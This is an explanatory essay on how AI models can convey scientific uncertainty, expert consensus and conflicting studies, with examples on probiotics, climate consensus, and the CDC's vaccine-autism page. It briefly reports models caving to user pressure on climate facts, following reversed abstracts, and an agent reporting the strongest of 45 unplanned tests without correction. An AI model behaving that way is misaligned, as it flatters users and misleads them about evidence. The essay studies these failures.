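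These models all date from early 2025 or before and had to choose a single option, so current assistants writing full answers may do better. McShane and Gal had found in earlier studies that the researchers who wrote the models' training text make the same mistake. A developer can easily test for this mistake by changing a p-value in the source from 0.049 to 0.051 and checking whether the assistant's conclusion changes. The assistant can avoid it by reporting the estimate and interval without the word "significant", as Schünemann and colleagues advise reviewers to do when explaining imprecision.

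### Do caveats make an answer useless?

Someone who asks whether to wear stockings on a flight wants an answer rather than a lecture on how imprecise the evidence is. If nine in ten interventions lack high-certainty evidence, it might seem that an honest assistant must hedge nearly everything, leaving readers unable to act on its answers.

Caveats such as "more research is needed" and "results may vary" apply to almost any study, so they can't help a reader tell a strong finding from a weak one. But GRADE's qualifiers vary with the evidence, and most add only one word. They also don't prevent a recommendation, since a cheap, harmless treatment that "may" help can be worth trying.

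Hedging everything to the same degree also misinforms people. Suppose an assistant writes that stockings "may help with some circulation problems". This is defensible, but readers can't tell from it that the evidence is strong for clots and weak for swelling. Readers already interpret probability words as closer to 50% than writers intend, and an unnecessary "may" makes this worse.

The Brier score, which developers can use in calibration training, penalizes excessive caution and overconfidence equally when the gap in probability is the same. If a claim has a 95% chance of being true but the wording leads readers to believe 60%, their expected score worsens by (0.60 − 0.95)², or about 0.12. It worsens by the same amount if the claim has a 60% chance and the wording suggests 95%. Excessive caution may do less harm than overconfidence when a treatment is dangerous, but it does more when the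 treatment is a vaccine that works.

Some claims need no qualifier. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow IPCC authors to state findings as fact when the evidence and understanding are overwhelming. An assistant should do the same for claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

### One answer, before and after

A parent asks whether probiotics will stop a nine-year-old from getting diarrhoea while taking antibiotics. A typical poor answer would be:

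> Yes, studies show that probiotics significantly reduce diarrhoea in children taking antibiotics. However, results may vary and more research is needed, so always consult your doctor.

An assistant could improve the poor answer with figures from an example table in the handbook chapter by Schünemann and colleagues, after checking for newer trials. The answer's confident first sentence is roughly right for children under five. In seven trials, probiotics cut the share of these children with diarrhoea from 22.3% to 8.9%, with moderate certainty. For older children, the share fell from 11.2% to 9%, and the interval for the difference ran from 5.3 percentage points fewer to 2.4 more. The reviewers rated the certainty for older children as low, taking off one level because many children were lost to follow-up and another for imprecision. The poor answer's caveats don't mention the child's age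 or these problems.

A better answer would be:

> Probiotics may slightly reduce the risk of diarrhoea at your child's age, or they may make no difference. In four trials with 624 children over five, about 11 in 100 had diarrhoea without probiotics and 9 in 100 with them. The true effect could be anything from about 5 fewer cases per 100 to 2 more. The evidence is better for children under five, for whom probiotics probably prevent about 13 cases per 100. Side effects such as rash and nausea were uncommon in both groups, but 5 of the 16 trials did not report on them. These figures may not apply if your child has a serious illness or a weakened immune system, so in that case it's best to ask the doctor first.

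## How can an assistant tell agreement from real dispute?

The answer about probiotics could rely on one review because researchers had already gathered and graded the trials. Often, though, an assistant finds only papers that seem to contradict each other. It then has to work out whether experts really disagree or the question is settled and only looks open. The number of papers on each side is a poor guide.

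### Measuring agreement

Scientific consensus is broad, evidence-based agreement among the relevant experts. Researchers can measure this agreement by surveying experts or by classifying the position each paper in a sample takes. Statements by scientific bodies have a profession's authority, but their wording is negotiated and they don't show how many members dissent. A systematic review assesses the evidence itself rather than experts' opinions of it.

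The best-known figures on whether humans are causing global warming come from teams led by Naomi Oreskes, Peter Doran, John Cook, Krista Myers and Mark Lynas:

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oreskes, 2004 | Coded 928 abstracts | 75% accepted human causation, none rejected it |
| Doran, 2009 | Surveyed 3,146 Earth scientists | 82% agreed, including 75 of 77 active climate specialists |
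| Cook, 2013 | Coded 11,944 abstracts | 97% of those taking a position agreed |
| Myers, 2021 | Surveyed 2,780 Earth scientists | 91% agreed, including 98.7% of 153 climate experts |
| Lynas, 2021 | Coded 3,000 papers drawn from 88,125 | 4 were sceptical |

Much of the argument about these figures concerns papers that take no position. Two thirds of Cook's abstracts took none, and the team left them out. David Legates and other critics included them. They also accepted only abstracts that explicitly blamed humans for most of the warming, found 41, and so put the consensus at 0.3%. But researchers writing about coral reefs have little reason to restate the cause of global warming. By Cook's count, 64 abstracts met the strict standard, while 9 explicitly put the human share below half. Lynas's headline figure of more than 99% counts papers that take no position as agreeing, but it stays above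 99% without them.

Richard Tol objected that Cook's volunteers had classified papers inconsistently, and he put the consensus at 91%. Cook's team replied that his correction implied the existence of about 300 papers rejecting human causation, which nobody had found. Tol accepts that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation, so the dispute is over a small difference in the size of a very large majority.

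The wording of the question matters more. Doran's team asked only whether human activity was a "significant contributing factor", which is a weaker claim than calling it the main cause. Many of the papers in Cook's sample studied the effects of warming or ways to limit it, so they assumed the human cause without testing it. The 97% therefore measures what researchers accept. An assistant should take the evidence from an assessment such as the IPCC's 2021 report, which put the warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s at about 1.06 °C and the human contribution at 1.07 °C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C.

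Agreement also applies to a particular claim at a particular time. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used a language model to classify papers on why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Agreement differed between families of material and shifted after major discoveries. The scores barely changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or switched models, but stable scores can still be wrong. Climate scientists likewise agree on the cause of global warming but much less on how strong it will be. The IPCC's likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.5 to 4 °C.

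### What agreement adds to the evidence

Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely, and each expert has a 70% chance of answering correctly. If ten experts reach the same answer from separate evidence, the odds that they are right are almost 4,800 to 1. If all ten are repeating one study, the chance that they are right is 70%, the same as for one expert.

An assistant that counts the papers supporting a claim can find wide agreement even when the evidence is thin. In 1980 a five-sentence letter in the New England Journal of Medicine reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received opioids. In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues traced 608 later citations of the letter. Of these, 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital.

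The evidence on climate is much broader. Laboratory measurements show how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, the oceans are warming, and the upper atmosphere is cooling as greenhouse theory predicts. Someone who can assess this evidence learns little more from knowing how many experts agree, but that number is a useful summary for everyone else.

An assistant can't judge consensus by its own sense of what "everyone knows." *Large language models eroding science understanding*, a 2026 study of how chatbots answer scientific questions, argues that models mostly give mainstream answers because mainstream science dominates technical writing on the internet. Those answers usually serve readers well, but a model trained on 400 papers repeating the opioid letter's claim would have picked it up too, so the assistant still has to trace citations back to the data.

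### Why counting papers fails

Counting how many studies found an effect and how many didn't is called *vote counting*. It can give the wrong answer in either direction.

In the invented puzzle experiment with 100 people, the effect was real but each study had only 17% power. If 20 laboratories run it, three or four will get a significant result, so a count of the results will show a large majority against the effect. There is about a one in 8,000 chance that more than half of the 20 reach significance, and running more studies of the same size makes a correct majority even less likely. A meta-analysis of the same 20 studies would estimate the effect at about 0.2, with an interval from roughly 0.11 to 0.29, which is clear evidence that the effect exists.

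If there is no effect, one study in 40 will still find a significant positive effect by chance, so 800 studies will produce about 20 such results. If researchers publish only those, the literature will contain 20 studies supporting a false claim and none against it.

In practice, more null results get published than that. With the rates in Franco's sample, only about 7% of the published studies would be positive, and a count would correctly go against the claim. But if researchers also measured five unrelated outcomes and reported the best, nearly half of the published papers would report an effect. That share would rise to 75% if significant results were ten times as likely to be published as null ones, which is the low end of the estimate by Briggs and colleagues.

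Agents are starting to pool effect sizes, which avoids the first error but not the second. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a set of agents that select studies, extract their results and run the whole meta-analysis, recording why they included each study. Selecting studies is still hard for such systems. In *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark built from 422 published meta-analyses, the best search placed 92% of the right studies among its first 200 results, but no agent ended up including more than 51% of them.

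### What the Consensus meter counts

The search tool Consensus has given millions of users a meter that works very much like vote counting. According to William & Mary Libraries, the tool tags each paper "yes", "no", "mixed" or "possibly", and the meter shows the balance.

In OpenAI's *Consensus uses GPT‑5 and the Responses API to complete weeks of research* (2025), the founders of Consensus stress the care taken before the tool counts papers. They describe separate agents that plan the search, find papers, read them and write the answer. The tool gives no answer if no relevant study meets its quality threshold. These safeguards affect which papers the meter includes but don't change how much each one counts.

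*A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, by the librarian Aaron Tay, is the most detailed independent assessment of the tool. Consensus first retrieves about 1,500 papers, then ranks them by relevance and by signs of "research strength" such as citations, recency and the journal's reputation. It summarises at most 10, 20 or 50 papers, depending on the mode. Its meter counts a study of 50 people as much as one of 5,000, and a tiny effect as much as a large one. For most paywalled papers the tool has only the title and abstract, so spin in an abstract could decide the meter's result.

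Tay's example is whether chess lessons improve children's school results. The meter showed 41% "yes", 12% "possibly", 24% "mixed" and 24% "no", which looked like a mild yes, although none of the "yes" papers was a randomised trial, systematic review or meta-analysis, and the stronger designs leaned towards "no". SMU Libraries, in a guide that uses the same example, concludes that the weight of evidence points to no causal effect. Tay was reviewing the tool for that library, so the two sources amount to one assessment.

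The tool displays the information that corrects the first impression, and Tay considers the meter a reasonable conversation starter. The tool also passed Tay's test by giving no answer when no relevant papers existed. But a reader in a hurry will stop at the percentages. An assistant with the same 17 or so papers could write, "More papers report a benefit than report none, but the best-designed studies mostly find no benefit."

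### Do the findings conflict at all?

A significant result and a null result can seem to conflict even when they are compatible. Suppose one puzzle experiment finds an effect of 0.42 and another finds 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 0.27, with a standard error of 0.28. Two runs of the same experiment would often differ by that much.

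Meta-analysts usually check for real differences between studies with I², the share of the variation in results that goes beyond chance. According to *Quantitative assessment of inconsistency in meta-analysis using decision thresholds*, I² has important limitations when there are only a few small studies or several very precise ones. Precise studies can differ by more than chance and still all show a worthwhile benefit. The paper therefore measures inconsistency against the thresholds that matter for a decision. Most readers mainly need to know whether some studies show a benefit worth having and others don't.

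Findings can also differ because the studies measured different things, such as different doses or tissues. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested whether models can work out which findings belong together. It used 44 invented reports from 12 laboratories, and some of the laboratories had swapped increases and decreases throughout their records. The models had to identify those laboratories by comparing experiments that two laboratories had run. One solution satisfied 23 of 24 logical constraints, while a rival satisfied 22 but fitted expected biology better.

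When the researchers stated the constraints directly, Claude Opus 5 found the better solution in 96% of cases. When it had to extract them from the reports, it did so in only 27% and mostly chose the biologically expected rival solution. Its success rate rose to 79% when the reports no longer favoured that rival. With the original reports, it reached 92% when it was asked to set out the problem formally and told that the experiments came in pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected by the reports, with a success rate of 65% on the original ones and 77% on the neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

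Preferring the expected biology is often sensible, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints is always better science. But here the instructions allowed only one faulty comparison, and the rival explanation needed two. A research assistant could reduce this risk by listing the results it is comparing and their conditions before deciding what they show.

### What the disagreement is about

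If the findings do conflict, the right form of answer depends on why.

Researchers sometimes disagree because they have different data. New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger phoned fast-food restaurants in both states and found no sign of lost jobs, while David Neumark and William Wascher collected payroll records and found some job losses. Card and Krueger then used the government's employment records, which showed little or no effect. An assistant should name the data behind each result and say which are most complete, rather than only report that "economists disagree", so that readers can check the evidence.

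Estimates of how fast the universe is expanding differ by method. Measurements based on nearby stars and supernovae give a rate of about 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while those based on the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang give about 67. Both are too precise for chance to be a good explanation of the gap. An assistant should report both figures and what each method assumes, rather than an average of 70, which would match neither.

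Studies can also disagree because their populations differ. In a British trial that began in the 1950s, the BCG vaccine prevented nearly 80% of tuberculosis cases in adolescents, but a much larger trial in southern India found no protection. A 1994 meta-analysis found average protection of about 50%, which is a poor forecast for either place. If the user hasn't said where they live, the assistant should ask or report the results by region.

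People can also agree on the numbers and still want different things. In a European trial with 23 years of follow-up, screening with a blood test prevented one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited, and led to about 12 extra diagnoses. Treatment can leave men incontinent or impotent. More research won't settle how a particular man should weigh those harms against a small reduction in his risk of dying from the cancer. The assistant should state the numbers and say that the choice depends on what he values.

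Finally, a small group may reject a conclusion that a large body of evidence supports. From 1987 the biologist Peter Duesberg argued that HIV does not cause AIDS. Drugs that suppress the virus later cut AIDS deaths sharply, which is hard to explain if the virus is harmless. An assistant should say that HIV causes AIDS. It should mention the dissent only if the user asks about it, and then include the evidence against it.

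A small minority of researchers can be right. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were almost alone in thinking that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. They then produced new evidence, trials showed that killing the bacteria stopped ulcers from returning, and most doctors changed their minds. So the assistant should look for what the dissenters have predicted or found, and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

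### False balance and false certainty

*False balance* means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Derek Koehler tested its effect in 2016 by showing people how a panel of economists had voted on various questions. On one, 93 agreed, 2 disagreed and 5 were uncertain. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They were worse than those who saw only the vote totals at telling which questions economists nearly all agreed on and which divided them.

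Giving both the numbers and a quotation from each side can still mislead readers. Megan Imundo and David Rapp found in 2022 that a balanced article made readers doubt the scientific consensus on climate change, and that a statement about the weight of evidence reduced this effect. A rebuttal may not fully work either. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites research in which false claims swayed an audience despite a fact-check. When asked about a myth, an assistant should probably give the correct finding first and describe the myth only briefly.

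Telling readers how much scientists agree helps, within limits. In a 2022 meta-analysis of experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues found that statements of consensus changed people's view of what scientists think by about half a standard deviation, but changed people's own factual beliefs by only 0.12 standard deviations. A bare "97% of scientists agree" may not persuade a doubtful reader, so an assistant should add a sentence or two on why scientists agree.

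*False certainty* is the opposite mistake, and readers may not notice any harm until the evidence changes. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues gave 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, which either included or left out the uncertainties. Everyone then read that the vaccine might be less effective than they had been told. Trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among people who had read the confident version (d = 0.34 for each). This was one online experiment, but it is a good reason not to call a question settled when a single new trial could reopen it.

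### How models handle conflicting studies

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that search assistants often give one-sided answers, but that doesn't show how they respond when a user doubts something well established. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) put sceptical questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three small open models. None responded with false balance. On climate, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. But it rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly, and after five rounds of pressure on climate it also stated basic facts less firmly. Cheon relied mainly on counts of certain phrases, which are a rough guide to what an answer conveys. The larger models in the UNESCO report gave way much more often, perhaps because users there challenged an answer the model had already given.

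Interpreting a set of studies that disagree is a separate skill. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about what the studies showed. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time. It scored 92% when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer and 41% when none did. The models did worst when the correct answer was that the effect was uncertain, and telling them to grade the evidence first didn't solve the problem.

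Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scepticism towards weak studies. Vote counting could also explain part of it, because reviewers often find a clear effect by pooling trials that were each too small to show one. The gap between 92% and 41% is also somewhat overstated, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged what each individual study showed.

Newer agents that search for evidence themselves still do poorly. Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested eight systems on questions from Cochrane reviews while blocking access to the reviews. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how many of its statements the review supported and how much of the review's conclusion it covered. The best system scored 0.337. Consumer tools such as Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence could find the reviews but still scored only 0.361 to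 0.522, and some of their answers contradicted the review. The scoring is strict because a true statement counts against the answer if it isn't in the review. Two experts also agreed on only 69% of those judgements.

Models also tend to rely on whatever they retrieve. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested seven older models and variants on abstracts whose findings the researchers had reversed, and all of them wrote coherent but false conclusions. The test was hard because every abstract was wrong in the same way, so only the model's own knowledge could have raised a doubt. Still, it shows that agreement among retrieved papers doesn't protect an assistant from an error they share.

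Asking a model for balance doesn't seem to help much. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) measured the share of claims in an answer that some sources supported and others contradicted. On 100 contentious questions, the share was 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and two prompts asking for more balance lowered it only to 50%. For Qwen3-32B, the stronger prompt raised it from 54% to 56%.

Developers should be careful about training a model to lower that figure. The measure treats a claim with nine sources for and one against the same as a claim with five on each side, so a model trained on it could learn to hedge a well-established fact because of a single crank website. Liu and colleagues offer a second measure that accounts for the ratio, but it still weights every document equally. A better test would include questions where good studies conflict and questions where one poor source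 contradicts a large body of evidence, and would reward the assistant for acknowledging a dispute only in the first kind.

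## What should it do when officials, experts and evidence conflict?

An assistant can easily discount a crank website that contradicts a large body of evidence, but it is harder to discount a government agency that is reliable on most other questions. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the country's main public health agency, changed its position on whether vaccines cause autism. Medical organisations objected within days, so an assistant that always trusted official health bodies would have found such bodies on both sides.

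### What the CDC changed

Until then, the CDC had said on its autism and vaccines page that studies had found no link between the two. In the new version, it wrote that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, told the New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

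The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", on the page with an asterisk. A footnote explained that this was because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The assistants tested by Singha Roy and colleagues mostly read only a short extract from the search results. An assistant that did the same here could have cited the page for the opposite of its new message.

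The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, had found no link between vaccines and autism. In December the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 studies published since 2010 and also concluded that vaccines do not cause autism.

### What the studies show

The modern scare began with a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on 12 children, which suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The Lancet retracted it in 2010. In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues published one of the best tests of the idea, using Danish national records on 657,461 children, of whom 6,517 had an autism diagnosis. The hazard ratio for autism in children who had received the MMR vaccine, compared with those who hadn't, was 0.93 (95% confidence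 interval 0.85 to 1.02).

This null result is informative. About 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so even the top of the confidence interval would mean only about 2 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. The study wasn't randomised, and parents who already suspected a problem might have avoided the vaccine, which could hide some harm. But Hviid's team also found no increase among children with an autistic brother or sister, whose parents had the most reason to worry.

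The CDC's new text is mainly about vaccines given in the first year of life, before most children get MMR. The evidence on these earlier vaccines is thinner than the evidence on MMR. In a 2012 report, the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between MMR and autism. It found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

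Researchers have since narrowed that gap. A 2013 CDC study compared 256 autistic children with 752 others and found no association between autism and the amount of immune-stimulating material in the vaccines they had received by the age of two. In 2025 a Danish team used records on 1.2 million children to study the aluminium in early childhood vaccines. For each extra milligram, the hazard ratio for neurodevelopmental disorders, a group that includes autism, was 0.93 (interval 0.90 to 0.97). Very few of these children had received no vaccines, so the study mostly compares children who received more aluminium with children who received less.

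The CDC could fairly have written that the evidence is stronger for MMR than for some of the other vaccines. Saying that a link is "not ruled out" is a much weaker point. No study can exclude an effect of every possible size, so the same could be said of any food or medicine.

### What the developers tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, sets out the values the company wants them to have. It tells Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also says Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". Deliberately vague answers are "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone.

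They also count selective emphasis as deception. An assistant that answered a worried parent by quoting only the Institute of Medicine's "inadequate" would break this rule without writing anything false. An assistant that praised the MMR studies and let the parent assume that researchers had examined every vaccine equally well would arguably break it too.

Askell and colleagues don't define a "good reason" for disagreeing with experts, and deciding what counts as one is the difficult part. The omission is partly deliberate. They generally prefer judgement to fixed rules because rules can't anticipate every situation, and they accept that relying on judgement makes the model less predictable and harder to evaluate.

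Their discussion of tarot applies here. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, as long as the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice. Similarly, an assistant can accurately answer "What does the CDC say about vaccines and autism?" by describing the new text, without endorsing it. But many parents who ask that probably want to know whether vaccines cause autism, which is a separate question, so an assistant should usually answer both.

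OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and it shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

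The previous year's version has more detailed guidance on disputed facts. OpenAI (2025) told the model to emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support" and to describe other significant views, giving each attention in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence. Where no valid opposing view exists, the model should avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older wording is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

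That wording doesn't resolve every conflict, because a view can have wide acceptance and poor evidence, or the reverse. The Spec's example of a factual question is whether the Earth is flat, on which officials, experts and evidence all agree. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach the model little about difficult cases.

The two companies differ more on who can change the answer. Suppose a firm builds a parenting app on one of their models and instructs it to present the CDC's new position as established fact. Anthropic lets firms restrict the topics Claude discusses, but they can't make it give false information that could deceive users or endanger their health. OpenAI let developers override the objective stance in their own products and admitted that users might not know, though it held ChatGPT itself to a stricter rule. Its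 separate usage policies forbid some deliberate deception.

### The principle for government purchases

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models the US government buys to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. To be truth-seeking, a model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

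Few scientists would object to that sentence, but it doesn't make clear what the model should say about the vaccine page. If the CDC's new text counts as reliable information, reliable sources contradict each other and the model should call the question uncertain. If only the studies count, the model should say that they have found no link. The order doesn't appoint anyone to decide which reading is right, and the agencies judging whether a supplier has complied belong to the same government that changed the page.

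The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance relies largely on contract terms and disclosure. Agencies must obtain documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. These requirements make it easier to see what a supplier intended, but they don't determine what a truthful answer about autism is. The order applies to government purchases, not public chatbots, though a company that sells the same model to everyone may still prefer not to maintain two versions of its answers.

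### Do assistants follow the rules?

Both developers concede that their models sometimes fall short of their published rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The rules are therefore better evidence of how a company wants its assistant to behave than of how it actually behaves.

Chatbots did relatively well on vaccines in Tiller's test, but the CDC's page still agreed with the research in February 2025, so the test doesn't show how chatbots respond when the two conflict. The MedMeta experiment is less encouraging, because its models followed abstracts whose findings had been reversed, and a search assistant could follow a web page that reverses the evidence in the same way.

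A developer could check this by asking the assistant the same question about vaccines with the CDC's old page in the search results, then with the new page, and then with neither. The assistant should change what it reports about the CDC's position, but its answer on whether vaccines cause autism should barely change. A small change is reasonable because an agency's change of mind can be a sign of new evidence, though much less so when a politician says he ordered it.

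### The case for deferring to experts

Most people who reject a scientific consensus are wrong, and an assistant that thinks it has found an error in one will usually be wrong too. Suppose experts are right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and an assistant that reads the papers itself is right on 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 23 questions, and the experts will be right on about 19 of those. An assistant that always preferred its own reading would get 20 questions wrong, compared with 5 if it always followed the experts.

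A firm rule to report the consensus also protects assistants against persuasion by users. It would have stopped models from giving way in the UNESCO test on climate science. Independent judgement requires interpreting conflicting studies well, which assistants failed to do in the tests against Cochrane reviews.

South Africa's AIDS policy shows that deferring to experts can save many lives. Around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki came to doubt that HIV causes AIDS, partly from reading dissident scientists online, and put several of them on an advisory panel. His government delayed providing drugs that suppress the virus. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard later estimated that the delay led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005. The exact number is debatable because they had to estimate how many people the government could have treated, but there is little doubt that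 the delay caused deaths.

The world's AIDS researchers were right and the South African government was badly wrong, so an assistant that trusted the experts would have done much better than one that trusted the authorities. Those are different rules in the vaccine case too. Mbeki also thought he was weighing the evidence for himself, which should worry anyone who wants an assistant to do the same.

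### The case for weighing the evidence independently

Consensus can lag behind the evidence. From the 1950s, many childcare experts advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly from fear that they would choke on their backs. In 2005, Ruth Gilbert and colleagues pooled the studies that had been available at each date. In those available by 1970, babies who slept on their fronts had about three times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs (odds ratio 2.93, interval 1.15 to 7.47). Large campaigns for back sleeping began only around 1990, and deaths then fell sharply. Gilbert's team estimated that acting on the evidence in 1970 might have prevented at least 50,000 deaths in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

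An assistant that could only repeat the consensus would have kept giving the dangerous advice for two decades. But the danger is easier to see in hindsight. The 1970 confidence interval was very wide, the studies were observational, and many other weak associations from that period must have failed to hold up. An honest reader in 1970 could have concluded only that front sleeping *may* be dangerous. That would have been enough to act on, since turning a baby over has little downside.

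Experts in the same field can also make the same mistake. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) flatly told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Doctors who specialised in infection control had learned to expect most respiratory diseases to spread by larger droplets over short distances. Many physicists and engineers who study airborne particles disagreed with the WHO, which later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. An assistant that deferred to experts would first have had to choose the right group.

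The arithmetic also changes when a field is less reliable. If experts are right on only 60 of the 100 questions and the assistant is still right on 80, they disagree on 44, and the assistant is right on 32 of those. A field whose consensus came from small studies with selective publication, as with ego depletion before the large replications, might be closer to 60 than to 95. But the assistant has to judge how reliable a field is, and it learned much of what it knows from the same experts. It will often share their mistakes, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

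Deferring to experts therefore seems the better default, except when there is a reason to depart from them that someone else can check. Such reasons could include a large study published after the experts' last statement, a correction for missing trials, or a chain of citations that leads back to a weak source like the five-sentence opioid letter. Finding a dissident's argument persuasive isn't enough, since a model may find the next user's argument persuasive too. An assistant applying this test would have had no good reason to follow the CDC's new page, but a modest one to question the sleeping advice in 1970.

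### When one judgement reaches millions

A doctor with a mistaken view misleads some patients, while others get a different answer from another doctor. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have an independent 10% chance of getting a question wrong. About 100 will be wrong, and a second opinion will usually expose the mistake. If all 1,000 rely on one assistant with the same 10% chance of error, usually none of them is wrong, but one time in ten they all are. The average number of errors is the same, but the errors are much harder to notice because a second opinion comes from the same source.

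Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people at once and they want to avoid a "homogenization of views". But they don't want it to keep quiet about falsehoods. OpenAI similarly treated refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda, since silence favours whatever people already believe.

Deferring to the consensus keeps a widely used model from spreading opinions of its own, but it also makes answers uniform. If every assistant had repeated the CDC's website, one edit to the site would have changed what millions of parents heard overnight. A developer that trained its model to trust the model's own assessments would have similar power, and could change those assessments with less publicity.

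It does no harm for everyone to hear the same answer to a settled question, such as whether smoking causes cancer. Uniform opinion is most harmful on open questions, where science depends on some people pursuing ideas that most of their colleagues think are wrong.

### Reporting the three separately

A middle course is for the assistant to report what experts think, what the studies found and what it makes of them itself, and to keep these apart. This is most useful when they differ. An assistant in 1970 could have written:

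> Most childcare experts advise putting babies to sleep on their fronts. The few studies that have compared sleeping positions found that the odds of sudden death were about three times as high for babies who slept on their fronts, though the true odds could be anywhere from slightly higher to more than seven times as high. I think back sleeping is probably safer. This goes against standard advice, so I suggest asking your doctor whether there is a reason for your baby to sleep on the front.

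A parent could follow the standard advice, act on the studies or ask someone else, and would know which they were doing. If the assistant's opinion was wrong, the parent would still have an accurate account of the standard advice and the studies.

On vaccines and autism, the assistant's view should match that of most experts, so it can combine them and keep the CDC's position separate:

> No, the evidence is strong that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no increase in autism among those who had the vaccine, and was large enough to rule out all but a very small one. There is less research on some of the vaccines given to younger babies, but large studies of their ingredients have found no link either. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that studies haven't ruled out a link. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the World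 Health Organization's vaccine safety committee both maintain that there isn't one.

Mentioning the CDC's position may create some false balance, even when the answer comes first. But leaving it out would be worse for American parents, who are likely to come across the CDC's page and may wonder why the assistant didn't mention it.

Readers may also treat the assistant's view as an extra expert opinion, even though the assistant formed it from the same papers and experts' writing. That view is the part of an answer most likely to change under pressure from a user. Anyone can check a statement about what the American Academy of Pediatrics thinks or what a Danish study found, but there is no outside record of the assistant's own view. A developer could create one by regularly asking its assistant a fixed set of disputed questions and publishing the answers, along with the reason for any that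 changed.

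## Do assistants select exciting results when they analyse data themselves?

Assistants now analyse data as well as read papers, so they can produce exciting results of their own. When given a neutral question, AI agents have mostly not selected for such results. But if the instructions state a belief, this can change which analyses they try and which one they report, and readers usually can't tell from the final report.

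In a small example from *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, data on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. Claude Code compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). Ten variables would make 45 pairs, and if no pair were related and the tests were independent, there would still be a 58% chance of at least one p-value that small. Claude Code did label the analysis exploratory, and someone who asks for interesting patterns will probably get one. But a p-value of 0.019 is much weaker evidence when it is the smallest of 45 than when it comes from a single planned test.

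### One dataset, many answers

A *specification* is one complete set of analysis choices: outcome, sample, controls and statistical model. Even a precise question allows many specifications. For example, several teams have used an international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. An analyst can use any of six survey questions or their average, and can measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country, how many arrive, or how arrivals change. With three possible groups of countries and three common types of model, there are 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 189 combinations before the analyst chooses survey years or control variables.

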